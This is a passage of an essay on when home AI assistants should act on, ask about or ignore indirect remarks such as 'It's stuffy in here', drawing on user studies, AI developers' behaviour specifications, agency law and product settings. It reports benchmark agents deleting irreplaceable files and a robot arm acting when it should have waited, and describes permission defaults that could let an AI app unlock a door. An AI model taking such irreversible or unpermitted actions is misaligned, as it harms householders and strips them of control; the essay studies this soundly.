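The REVOIR experiments found nearly the opposite with other models, which asked very little when they had more time to reason. The instructions may explain part of the difference. When Li and colleagues spelled out what each reply had to contain, GPT-6 Astra handled both versions of a task correctly in 98 per cent of pairs, up from 77 per cent. A designer can therefore change how readily a model asks by changing what seems to be only the format, which is another reason to leave the choice between acting and asking to ordinary software.

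Frequent questions may also make the answers worse. Suppose 10 in 100 commands are mistakes, and the assistant asks the user to confirm every command. If she listens each time and wrongly confirms one mistake in ten, 1 mistake gets through. If she says yes to half of all questions without listening, between 5 and 6 get through. If needless questions about lamps led her to stop listening, they would have made the question about the oven less useful.

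It is hard to tell how quickly such a habit forms. Grannen and colleagues report that participants agreed to the robot's plans 31.9 per cent of the time. This may mean that they turned down the rest, in which case they were clearly still listening, or it may be the share of all actions that the robot proposed. Either way, each person packed only three bags with the robot, which is a much easier test than an assistant that asks about the heating every evening for a year.

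### Asking about something the assistant would refuse

People also draw conclusions from the fact that a robot asks at all. If someone tells a robot to punch a student and it replies "Do you mean Alice or Bob?", it seems willing to punch one of them. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, explain this with Grice's maxims. Cooperative speakers ask only for information they need, and a robot that will refuse anyway doesn't need to know which student was meant.

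To test this, they showed 80 people one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office tells a humanoid robot to steal the cash box. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the question were more likely to think the robot would consider the theft permissible, and they rated its reply less appropriate and the robot less intelligent. They also considered the theft somewhat more permissible themselves. The evidence for this last effect was strong, though much weaker than for the other three.

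The experiment can't show whether the question weakened people's objection to stealing or the refusal strengthened it, since no group saw a neutral reply. The finding about what people expect of the robot is easier to trust and matters most for a home assistant. If a visiting child says "Open the door" and the assistant asks "The front door or the back door?", the child will reasonably conclude that the assistant is going to open one of them.

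Jackson and Williams therefore have the robot check whether each interpretation is permissible and possible before it speaks. If several are, it asks only about those. If none is, it explains why. If exactly one is, it says it assumes the person meant that one and starts. In their example, a person asks for "the vase", and the robot fetches the plastic one because it may not touch the fragile one. They acknowledge that the robot should wait for confirmation when a wrong assumption could do serious damage. After a hint, it should be even more careful, because the speaker may not want any action.

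### Wording a question after a hint

An assistant should therefore check what it is allowed and able to do before it asks a question. The best wording for the question depends on what the assistant is unsure about.

| What the assistant doesn't know | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Whether she wants anything done | "Would you like me to do anything about the air?" |
| Which action she wants | "Shall I open the window or turn on the fan, or did you mean something else?" |
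| Whether it has the details right | "Shall I heat the oven to 180 degrees now?" |

Jackson and Williams suggest how to word the second question when a request has many possible meanings. They advise against "Can you be more specific?", because the speaker presumably thought she had been clear and the question doesn't tell her what went wrong. Naming two or three likely actions shows her what the robot has understood, and adding "something else" lets her reject them all. After a hint, the options should include doing nothing, so the assistant could end with "or leave it as it is?"

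A question with named choices is also harder to answer out of habit than a yes-or-no question, because she has to say "window" or "fan", and a speech recogniser is less likely to mistake a cough for consent. If she doesn't answer, the assistant should leave the window shut and not repeat the question. The exception is a remark like "It's hard to breathe in here", after which silence may mean that she needs help.

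The wording should also respect her reasons for hinting. If her partner likes the room warm, "Did you just ask me to open the window?" forces her to admit or deny a request she chose not to make. "Shall I open the window?" is an offer she can accept or decline.

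## Actions that cannot be undone: written rules for agents and a test of them

If an assistant acts without asking first, the harm from a mistake depends on how reversible the action is. Nearly every command to a home device has an opposite, but the opposite command doesn't always undo the effects of the first. For example, closing a window doesn't dry a floor that got wet while it was open.

| Mistaken action | Opposite command | What the opposite command leaves behind | Who may bear the harm | Who might notice in time |
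|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater turned on | Turn it off | The electricity bill, a bad night's sleep | Whoever pays, anyone in the room | Anyone in the room, but nobody if it is empty |
| Window opened in rain | Close it | A wet floor, a missing cat | The household, the neighbours below | Someone who hears the rain or feels the draught |
| Oven turned on | Turn it off | A melted tray, a burnt dinner, fire damage | Everyone in the building | Someone who smells it, perhaps too late |
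| Front door unlocked | Lock it | Whatever happened while it was open | Everyone who lives there | Often nobody, because the door looks the same |

How quickly a command can be reversed is a poor guide to how long its effects last. A lock turns back in about a second, while an overheated bedroom may take an hour to cool. Ranking devices by reversal speed would put the front door among the safest, even though relocking it does not undo a theft that happened while it was unlocked.

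Harm also builds up differently from device to device. A 2-kilowatt heater left on for eight hours uses 16 kilowatt-hours, and each hour adds the same amount to the bill. An oven turned on with a plastic tray inside does no damage for several minutes and then ruins the tray. An unlocked door usually leads to no harm, but the loss can be severe if somebody walks in.

The risk from an unlocked door therefore depends heavily on how long it takes someone to notice. Suppose the chance of an intruder is one in 10,000 for each minute the door is unlocked (an invented figure). The risk is then 0.05 per cent over five minutes and 4.7 per cent over an eight-hour night. A message to a resident's phone that cuts the eight hours to five minutes lowers the risk by a factor of more than 90, although it doesn't make the unlocking any more reversible.

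The person who hinted may not bear the harm or be able to undo it. If she says "It's stuffy in here" on her way out, and the assistant opens a window and rain gets in, her partner is left with the wet floor. Repairing the harm may also require a person, since the assistant can close the window but can't mop the floor.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address", and a hint is one such situation. The revision adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom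 America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

The revised text also limits what a model may do with such inferences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post comparing the old and new versions, quotes a passage about people who might change their minds on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email. The model may raise the point, but it should not treat its prediction of the person's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". The same distinction applies to hints. An assistant may accurately predict that a woman who finds the room stuffy will open the window within ten minutes, but she hasn't decided to yet, and she may prefer to finish her chapter first.

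The principles on physical and other side effects are older. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added them in September 2025, when its models had begun to act as agents. OpenAI (2025) set them out at length in the October 2025 version, which the latest revision has replaced. Under that version, the assistant should prefer approaches that disturb users and other people as little as possible and that it can easily reverse by itself. For example, when a user asks it to clean up old promotional emails, the assistant should propose archiving them instead of deleting them.

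The October 2025 text forbade the assistant to pursue goals that "aren’t directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user describes trouble with a peer, the assistant may suggest what to say but must never message the peer itself. Read strictly, this rules out opening a window after a mild hint such as "It's stuffy in here", which neither states nor dictates an action. Yet the same section told the assistant to work out what the user wants even when she gives no instruction, as when she pastes in an error message and hopes for an explanation. The two rules are compatible if the assistant's next action determines which one applies, since a user can quickly ignore an unwanted explanation but can't take back a message sent to a colleague.

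OpenAI asked for caution from agents whose goals are unclear, and defined it as minimising "expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". This is a better rule for homes than "if in doubt, do nothing", because failing to act can also be a mistake. An assistant that takes a remark for a request may let rain in, but someone could die if it takes a call for help as just a remark.

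OpenAI also wanted the user and the assistant to agree in advance on a scope of autonomy: what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. Every scope needed a time limit, after which the assistant had to stop until the user confirmed a new scope. OpenAI warned against scopes so narrow that people get used to confirming everything. A household could agree on a scope for complaints. After a remark about stuffy air, for example, the assistant might be allowed to run the fan for an hour, but to open the window only while someone is in the room and the weather is dry. The assistant would then only need to judge whether a particular remark falls within the agreed scope.

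The October 2026 revision kept the principle on side effects but moved it from the highest level of authority, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already do. The change could matter in a shared home, where someone who says "Stop worrying about side effects and just do it" may be waiving a protection that her sleeping partner relies on. A designer can avoid this by putting the limits on locks and ovens in ordinary software, so that a single remark can't remove them.

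### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible reading of what a person wants, taking their words neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

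Anthropic says Claude should weigh how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. When Claude works alone on a long task, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic suggests making clear, reversible choices so that work can continue. However, pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

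Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what somebody told it to do. A hint could fall under either standard. If the speaker meant "It's stuffy in here" as a request, opening the window follows her instruction, but if she was only remarking on the air, Claude acted without one. Since Claude can't be sure which she meant, it makes sense to apply the higher standard to the extent that the request is in doubt. This favours the fan over the window even when both would freshen the room equally well.

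### When words give an agent authority

Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem between people for much longer. An estate agent, ship's captain or housekeeper acts for someone else, called the principal, whose instructions rarely cover everything. In 2006 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published its *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US common law that courts often follow.

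Under section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal designates or implies by her words or conduct, and whatever else is necessary or incidental to her objectives. His authority depends on how he reasonably understands her when he decides how to act. If he knows what she means by an expression, that meaning counts. Otherwise, her words mean what a reasonable person in his position would take them to mean, given the context, the facts he has notice of and his duty of loyalty to her.

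A hint can therefore authorize an action. Suppose a homeowner tells her housekeeper, "The spare room gets stuffy", and he knows from last summer that she says this when she wants the window open. He has authority to open it, although she never mentioned a window. He would not have that authority if he knew that she grumbles about every room and wants nothing done.

According to the commentary to the section, when an act would have serious legal consequences for the principal beyond the transaction she asked for, a reasonable agent should doubt that she meant to authorise it. Pledging her property as security for a debt is one such act. By analogy, the more an action could harm the householder, the less a vague remark can count as permission for it.

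The section does not bind a home assistant directly, because under the *Restatement* a computer program cannot be an agent and is only an instrument of the person who uses it. The section is still a useful standard for designers because it separates what the speaker privately wanted from what her words reasonably conveyed.

### One complaint under all three

Suppose at 10:30 p.m. a woman says the assistant's name, adds "It's stuffy in here", and starts getting ready for bed. The assistant can run a ceiling fan or open a ground-floor window. On three earlier evenings, she made the same remark, the assistant asked about the window, and she said yes. Tonight, rain is due at midnight. None of the three texts was written for window motors, so the table shows how they would probably apply.

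| Text | Central question | Fan | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | What does she want, and which way of providing it has the smallest and most reversible side effects? | Turn it on and tell her | Ask, and mention the rain |
| Claude's constitution | What does she most plausibly want, and how bad would a mistake be? | Probably turn it on | Probably ask |
| *Restatement*, section 2.02 | Would a reasonable agent take her words as authority? | Authorised, if the remark reasonably counts as a request | Doubtful: her earlier answers count in favour, the rain and the hour against |

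The results are close, but the reasons differ, as a change in the facts shows. If there were no rain, the assistant might open the window because of the three earlier evenings, then learn that she had wanted nothing. Under section 2.02, a human agent in the assistant's place would still have had authority, because his understanding was reasonable when he acted. Under OpenAI's principles, opening the window would still have been a poor choice, because the assistant could have used a fan and switched it off without a trace. An agent can have authority to do several things and still choose badly among them.

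Now suppose her partner is asleep by the window. OpenAI's October 2025 text covered disturbance to people other than the user, and Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harm to third parties. Section 2.02 concerns only the principal who spoke. If both partners are principals, her remark alone can't establish what he has authorised.

Finally, suppose that last week she said, "When I complain about the air, just open the window, I don't care about the rain." Under section 2.02 this is nearly conclusive, because the assistant now knows exactly what she means. The Model Spec also lets her override the default on side effects. Anthropic gives weight to her right to make such choices about her own home, though Claude would still have to consider the sleeping partner. Her instruction makes a later complaint close to a command, so the assistant can be fairly sure what she wants without asking each evening.

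### A test with unstated limits

Rules like these help only if models follow them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents respect limits that users expect but never mention. Its 205 scenarios use actions from Apple's Shortcuts app for the iPhone, such as managing files, calendars and sound settings. In 56 of them, a careless agent would do something severe and irreversible. A typical request is "Delete old documents to free up space", where the user obviously doesn't want to lose a current project or the only copy of a file.

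Each scenario works as follows.

1. The agent receives the request and a description of three to five apps or services, with the actions each one offers. It does not receive the hidden rules of the scenario.
2. It chooses one action at a time, such as listing the files or checking the backups. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone by following a written specification, and reports the result.
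3. The agent continues until it declares the task finished or reaches 50 steps.
4. A third model, GPT-5.2, checks the record of actions and the final state of the phone against a list of typically three to five criteria, such as "checked the backup status before any deletion".

An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion. Some criteria require it to do the task and others forbid particular actions, so an agent that refused everything would fail. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also report the average share of criteria met. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent of all scenarios but met an average of 72.7 per cent of the criteria per scenario. The pass rate is more informative for irreversible actions, because an agent could meet three criteria out of four by freeing up space, keeping the favourites and reporting what it did, but still delete an irreplaceable file.

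The table shows how some of the models did on the 56 scenarios with catastrophic risks. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Scenarios passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 27 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3p1 | 18 | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 30.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 10.7% |
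| Gemma 3n E4B | 3 | 5.4% |

The top three models' scores differ by only one scenario, so their order isn't meaningful. The test has only 56 scenarios, so the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.5's score is about 13 percentage points either way. The gap between the leading models and the small open ones is far too large to be due to chance, which matters for any assistant that runs on a small model inside the home.

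These figures measure failure on scenarios chosen for their difficulty, not how often agents fail in everyday use. While developing the scenarios, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a model attempt each one, and made it harder if the model succeeded. They then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it perfectly. If one real request in 100 contained a trap this difficult and an agent fell into half of them, it would fail on one request in 200 for this reason, but nobody knows the true proportion of such requests. The results do show that each trap was avoidable, since at least one leading model avoided it, and that no model avoided the traps reliably.

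GPT-5 passed more scenarios than either of its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Extra reasoning time raised the overall scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points. More capable models have since replaced all of these and may do much better, but the uneven progress is a reason to test each new model before letting it control appliances such as ovens.

The agents also could not ask the user anything. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose this because people often don't want interruptions from an assistant working in the background. In many of the deletion scenarios, though, the obvious safeguard would have been to ask something like "Shall I delete these twelve files?" The test therefore measures how well an agent finds the limits by itself, and understates how safe it could be if it were able to ask.

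### From deleted files to a hint about the air

Every request in *Implicit Intelligence* is explicit. Someone who says "Delete old documents" wants some documents deleted, and the agent has to find out which ones she would want to keep. If she only hints, the agent also has to find out whether she wants anything deleted at all. "This phone is nearly full" could be a request to clear some space or an explanation of why she is buying a new phone.

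An assistant can therefore fail on a hint in two ways, by misjudging whether it is a request or by overlooking a reason not to act on it. It may correctly conclude that "It's stuffy in here" was a request to open the window and still overlook the rain, the cat or the fact that everyone is about to leave. High accuracy on the meaning of hints, as in the tests with simulated homes, does not prevent this second error, and a perfect score in *Implicit Intelligence* would not show that an agent avoids the first by leaving mere remarks alone. A combined test could give each scenario in three versions, with an explicit request, a hint and a remark that calls for no action, and keep the hidden limits the same.

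The causes of failure carry over more directly. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met some but not all of the criteria and could have found the missing information. Many agents acted on what they saw at the start without looking further. Others turned on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on. Some changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

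An assistant could make all three mistakes in a home. It might open the window without checking the forecast, or turn on the heater without noticing that its thermostat is set to 12 degrees. Leaving a temporary change in place may be the most common mistake after a complaint, because complaints are about the present. Someone who says "It's freezing in here" at nine in the evening wants warmth that night, and probably doesn't want the heater still running when she leaves for work. An assistant that records the earlier setting and restores it after an hour limits the harm even if it misunderstood her.

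Checking first is also low-risk, because looking up the forecast or the position of a window changes nothing in the room. The assistant can therefore do it after every possible hint, even one it will probably ignore.

### The same doubt about a fan and a window

A phone can often restore a deleted file and show an agent exactly which files exist. In a home, it is harder to undo an action or know everything that is there. In their October 2026 survey, *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues examine what changes when an agent moves from operating a computer to operating a robot. They list five physical constraints: some actions can't be undone, and the agent sees only part of its surroundings, can't fully simulate what will happen, must keep up with events and sometimes can't verify the outcome. Together, these constraints make it harder for an agent to reverse its errors.

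The constraints make each other worse. An assistant with no camera in the bedroom doesn't know about the cat on the windowsill, can't predict whether it will jump, and won't find out that it has gone. So how the assistant should act when it is 80 per cent sure that the speaker wants fresh air depends on the device. It can turn on the fan and see how she reacts. If she says "No, leave it", it switches the fan off and has learned something for next time, and the mistake has bothered her about as much as a question would have. It can't test its guess this way by opening a ground-floor window as she leaves the house, because any evidence of a mistake would arrive after the damage. There it has to resolve its doubt first, by checking, asking or waiting, just as a voice assistant can wait for the end of a sentence before a risky action.

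Chen and colleagues divide an agent's work into five functions: perceiving the situation, anticipating the effects of possible actions, planning, acting and verifying the result. Anticipation and verification matter most when an action is hard to undo. Before the assistant opens the window, it should estimate how much rain will come in. After it locks the door again, it should check that the door is secure and not rely on the lock's status alone, because the bolt can be out while the door stands ajar.

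Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined, only 5 explicitly assess anticipation and 3 assess verification. Most concentrate on acting, and an agent can finish a task in those benchmarks without foreseeing anything if nothing goes wrong. A manufacturer that wants to know whether its assistant foresees a wet floor will have to build its own test, with simulated rain, an open window and nobody at home.

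## Products that act on complaints, and what their users want

Some cars already act on complaints. In *The Best Way to Get Your Coffee*, Streefkerk (2021), design manager at the car voice assistant company Cerence, writes that these assistants are gaining the ability to turn on the heater when someone says "I am cold".

Acting on a complaint about the cold is easier in a car than in a living room, because a car has few temperature controls and a driver who didn't want heat can turn it off within seconds. Asking her first also takes some of her attention off the road. If that makes a question twice as much of a nuisance as assumed earlier for a heater, the assistant should never ask, and should turn on the heat whenever the probability that she wants it is above 0.5.

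Streefkerk asks where the guardrails should be and gives two harder cases. If a car has been parked in the sun on a 35-degree day and the driver says "It is hot inside", the assistant should first open all the windows for a few minutes. "I am bored" suggests no particular action. Her example of a successful hint is her husband calling from the terrace at four in the afternoon, "Is the coffee machine still on?" She brings him a coffee with milk because she is standing next to the machine and has known him for years, whereas an assistant in a new car has no such history with the driver.

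### Alexa Hunches

Amazon's assistant, Alexa, can act even when no one has complained. It guesses when a device is not in the state the household would want, and such a guess is called a Hunch. In an example from TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*, someone says "Goodnight" while a light is still on, and Alexa offers to turn it off. The user has to agree, aloud or on her phone. Alexa bases these guesses on when people talk to it and when they use their devices, according to Grossman's *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020).

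Alexa makes suggestions by default, but a user can turn them off in the app or by saying "Disable Hunches", according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. Alexa acts unasked only after the user has set this up. The user can then choose among lights, plugs and switches, and groups of devices, according to Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*. Heating has a separate setting, described in Amazon's *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches*, which lets Alexa set a sleep or away temperature on only one thermostat.

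Most of these actions save energy, such as turning off a forgotten light or lowering the heating in an empty house. If Alexa wrongly concludes that everyone has gone out, somebody may be left in the dark for a moment. A mistake with a door lock would be more serious. Gizmodo's *Alexa Can Now Proactively Act on Hunches on Its Own* (2021) reports that Amazon first gave the impression that automatic actions covered locks, then said they did not. Amazon's current list of these actions doesn't mention locks either.

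Grossman also writes that Hunches stop controlling a Honeywell Home thermostat if its owner sets a temperature schedule in the manufacturer's app, and that the app warns her of this beforehand. Her explicit choice therefore takes priority over Alexa's inference. The same principle would suit hints. If a household has set the bedroom to 18 degrees at night, one remark about the cold is a weak reason to override that setting.

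### SwitchBot's two assistants

In August 2026 the device maker SwitchBot launched kata, an assistant built on a language model. If a user says that a room feels dark or too hot, kata can "suggest relevant actions", according to the company's announcement (SwitchBot, 2026). In the press, the headline of *SwitchBot just launched an AI smart home assistant* (Wilmot, 2026) made a stronger claim, that the assistant "understands exactly what you want".

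A user has to open an app and tap an icon before she can talk to kata. If she then writes "The room feels dark", she almost certainly wants something done, and the main doubt is which action she wants. To settle that, kata asks before acting if the room, device or setting is missing, or if several devices match, according to SwitchBot's product page. It also changes settings that nobody mentioned when a request depends on them. For example, it will turn on a camera's motion detection so that it can send alerts, and then tell the user. That is reasonable for the person who asked, but other people in the home may not want the camera to detect their movements.

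The company also sells a robot called KATA Friends, which takes spoken commands for lights, curtains, air conditioners, vacuum cleaners and other devices. It does not control door locks; SwitchBot says this is for home security.

Other manufacturers treat locking and unlocking differently. According to Schlage (2023), Alexa locks a Schlage lock on a simple voice command but does not unlock it until the owner has entered a password in the app and enabled unlocking by voice. Google Assistant similarly required a spoken PIN to open a door or garage but not to close it, according to instructions for using it with home devices quoted in the forum thread *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*.

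| Product | After a complaint or a guess | Door locks |
|---|---|---|
| Cerence's car assistant | Turns on the heater after "I am cold" | Not described |
| Alexa, default settings | Offers to act and waits for a yes | Locks a Schlage door on command, unlocks only if the owner has enabled it |
| Alexa, automatic actions on | Operates lights, plugs, switches and one thermostat | No automatic actions, as of January 2021 |
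| kata, in SwitchBot's app | Suggests actions | Not described |
| KATA Friends | Takes commands for many devices | Not supported |

Treating locking as safer than unlocking makes sense when the user gives a command. It is riskier when the user only hints, because an assistant that locks the door when someone says "I'm just taking the bins out" could lock her out.

### What Home Assistant's owners can allow

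Home Assistant is free software that runs devices from many manufacturers, usually on a small computer in the owner's home. It has a simple assistant for fixed commands, and owners can add a language model. "Turn on the kitchen light" goes to the simple assistant, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" may go to the model. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) gives a cautious example in which the model might respond to "It's dark" by asking whether the user would like some lights on, and the device then listens for an answer. This arrangement is fast, but it sends hints, the hardest remarks to interpret, to the less predictable assistant.

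Owners choose which devices a voice assistant can reach. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*, this is meant to prevent anyone from operating locks and garage doors by accident. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* says that nothing is available to the assistant until the owner allows it, but one owner, Linwood, reports in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant* that the default settings had made one of his door locks available but not the other. A single forum post can't show how common this is, but it is a good reason to check the list of available devices before using the assistant.

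Since October 2026, owners have also been able to connect an outside AI app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, in one click (Nijhof, 2026, *2026.10*). The app then gets sets of tools for reading and changing things in the home. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes three main settings.

| Setting | Default for new connections | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expose all AI tools | On | The app can use every set of tools, including sets that other software adds later |
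| Require an administrator account | On | Other members of the household cannot connect an app this way |
| Read-only | Off | When on, the app can look things up but change nothing |

One built-in set, called Device control, can access only the devices that the owner has made available to voice assistants. The other set can perform any action in the system, and only administrators can use it. With the default settings, an administrator who connects an AI app therefore gives it access to the front-door lock, even if he has kept that lock off his voice assistant. To prevent this, he has to turn off the first setting and select Device control alone.

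The AI app may have its own safeguard. Claude asks for permission before it uses a tool, unless the user chooses to always allow that tool. That choice applies to everything the tool can do. The broader set includes a tool called "Call action", which can turn on a lamp or unlock a door, so a user who chooses "always allow" to avoid approving each lamp request also lets Claude unlock the door without asking.

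### Whether people want the help

For *Understanding Circumstances for Desirable Proactive Behaviour of Voice Assistants* (2022), Nima Zargham and colleagues interviewed 15 people to learn when they would want a voice assistant to step in. The participants looked at storyboards in which an assistant spoke up or acted by itself in everyday situations. Many saw benefits, particularly for urgent or critical problems, but participants also worried that the assistant would intrude, disturb people who were together and take decisions away from them. Interviews with 15 people about storyboards can't show how many households would want such an assistant, and someone who likes the idea may feel differently after a month of using one.

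For *What Could Possibly Go Wrong When Interacting with Proactive Smart Speakers?* (2022), Jing Wei and colleagues put speakers in 13 participants' homes for three weeks. The speakers started conversations by asking short survey questions, and the researchers recorded 1,213 interactions, or between four and five per participant per day. Errors were frequent even though the questions were simple, and recovering from them took time. The speakers didn't operate anything, so the findings are more relevant to asking than to acting. If an error makes the user hear and answer a question again, the question becomes at least twice as much of a nuisance.

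Neither study put an assistant that acted on complaints into anyone's home. The worries in the interviews and the errors in the field trial are both reasons to interrupt people less, but they don't show whether people would rather have a fan come on by mistake or hear another question about it.

### A robot that waits for no words

*Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that can help without even a verbal hint. The arm watches a table, and when a person has moved something, it decides whether to help.

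1. A depth camera detects that something on the table has changed and waits until the scene is still.
2. The software gives a language model one picture from before the change and one from after, with a number on each object.
3. The model decides to pick up an object, place it somewhere or wait. Its instructions are to act only if the person's next move is unambiguous.
4. If its reasoning names the same object three times in a row, the software fixes that choice. If the reasoning wavers between objects, the robot usually asks the person to choose, with waiting as one of the options.
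5. The arm moves the object, and the camera checks the result.

In one task, the person adds a number block to an unfinished sum, and the robot supplies the answer. In another, the robot sorts the last fruit or vegetable onto the right mat. In a third, it moves a potato to the cutting board after the person puts down a peeler. The researchers compared the robot with no request in its instructions, with a broad one ("Help the human organize the items on the table"), and with an exact one.

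| | No request | Broad request | Exact request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately when one action was right (120 events) | 95.0% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Acted when acting and waiting were both acceptable (90 events) | 45.6% | 73.3% | 61.1% |
| Acted when it should have waited (60 events) | 23.3% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

The differences in the first row could be due to chance. All six failures without a request came from the sorting task, where the robot sometimes put the right item in the wrong place. Nine of the appropriate responses were questions that led to the right plan.

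The last row matters most for hints. When no object on the table would help, a request made the robot more likely to move one anyway. The increase is clear for the exact request and borderline statistically significant for the broad one. A home assistant that interprets "It's stuffy in here" as a request might similarly operate a device merely because it expects that one of them must help. Even without a request, the robot acted wrongly in almost a quarter of these cases. Its design may contribute, because the robot can no longer wait once its software has selected an object.

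In an earlier version of *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that people may disagree about what an indirect cue requests. Watching what someone does avoids that problem but creates a similar one. When someone lays out "3 + 4 =" in blocks, the researchers count completing the sum as appropriate, but that person may be enjoying the sum and want to finish it himself, which a picture of the blocks doesn't show.

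Products that act without a spoken or written request usually rely on permission from an earlier choice. SwitchBot's AI Hub triggers preset actions when its cameras detect certain events, such as turning on a floor lamp when someone is using a phone, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *SwitchBot AI Hub*. Mutlu's *AI as Design Material* describes how the Apple Watch asks a wearer who seems to have fallen whether she is all right, then calls emergency services after 60 seconds. Mutlu calls the threshold for that call high, but by LookOut's rule it should be fairly low, because missing a real fall is much worse than making an embarrassing call, and the wearer has 60 seconds to stop it.

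### What acting on a complaint can take away

A woman who comes home and says "It's freezing in here" may want her partner to sympathize or fetch her a blanket. If the heater comes on instead, the system has treated her remark as a request about the room when she was telling him about her day. This does little harm if it happens once, but if every complaint at home sets off a device, people may complain less, much as visitors to the museum lowered their voices near the robot.

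Acting at once also makes a hint harder to deny. If the fan starts as soon as she says the room is stuffy, her partner can see that the assistant treated her remark as a request. She might still say, "I didn't ask for that, it does it by itself." This excuse works better with a machine than with a person, especially if the household knows the machine often gets things wrong. But she would still have to explain herself, and she had hinted so that she wouldn't have to. An offer sent to her phone would avoid this, since only she would see it.

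Acting on even a correct guess can be unwelcome. A user may want the window open but prefer to open it herself, because she likes to look out at the street. The probability that she wants something done doesn't measure whether she wants someone else to do it.

Corrections also add up. Suppose a household makes ten complaints a day and means three of them as requests. People would have to correct an assistant that acts on every complaint seven times, while they would have to ask one that ignores complaints plainly three times. If a correction takes as much effort as a request, acting on every complaint creates more than twice the work. The correction may also fall to someone other than the person who complained, such as a partner in the next room who has to get up and turn the heater off.

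### When speaking or moving is hard

These arguments are weaker for people who find it hard to ask plainly. For a man who can't reach a switch and speaks through an eye-tracking keyboard, every word takes effort, and without an assistant he may depend on another person to adjust the heating. An assistant that turns on the heater after "Cold" could let him manage his own room, so acting on a single word may increase his independence.

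The rule for acting or asking can represent this. With the losses assumed earlier for a heater, the assistant should act when the probability of a request is above 0.75. Suppose that for this man the loss from a missed request is 12 instead of 4, and the loss from a question is 4 instead of 1. Then asking is never worthwhile, and the assistant should act when the probability is above 0.25.

However, his disability may also make a mistake worse, because he can't walk over and turn the heater off. If the loss from a mistaken action is also 12, the assistant should ask when the probability that he wants the action is between 0.33 and 0.67, and act above that, which is not far below the original threshold. A switch that lets him stop the assistant's last action with one movement would help more than better guesses would, because it would reduce the loss from a mistake and so make it reasonable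 to act at a lower probability.

Designers shouldn't assume that a user who depends on others for much of the day wants more automation in general. He may care a great deal about deciding for himself when the curtains open. The user should be able to make the assistant quick to act on some things and leave others entirely to him.

### Permissions set in advance

A standing permission lets the household decide beforehand which types of action the assistant may take after a hint. The woman who dislikes interference can limit the assistant to offering help, while the man with the eye-controlled keyboard can let it run his heater and lights after a single word. Both have time to think about what could go wrong before they decide. Alexa's automatic temperatures work roughly like this, because the user allows a particular change under particular conditions.

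The types have to describe what an action does, though, and the types in current products often describe only the device.

| Permission | What it may also allow |
|---|---|
| Plugs | Cutting the power to a freezer, or starting a heater with a towel over it |
| Button-pressing devices, such as SwitchBot's Bot | Pressing whatever button the device is fixed to, including one that opens the garage |
| Ready-made scenes | Every step in the scene, including any that somebody adds later |
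| All AI tools | Tools that did not exist when the owner agreed |

Gizmodo's writer was glad that Alexa's automatic actions did not extend to his connected coffee maker. They might have extended to an ordinary coffee maker if he had plugged it into a smart plug. A better permission would specify the effect and its limits, such as "warm the bedroom to at most 20 degrees, while someone is in it, for up to an hour". It would treat opening and closing as separate actions, and it would not automatically cover new devices.

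Permissions also don't help the assistant tell whether a particular remark is a request. If a user lets it turn on the fan after any complaint, it will still do so when she only wanted sympathy, but she has agreed to put up with that mistake in return for not having to ask. This is a fair trade for a fan but would be a poor one for a window, because she can't foresee the weather on every evening the permission covers.

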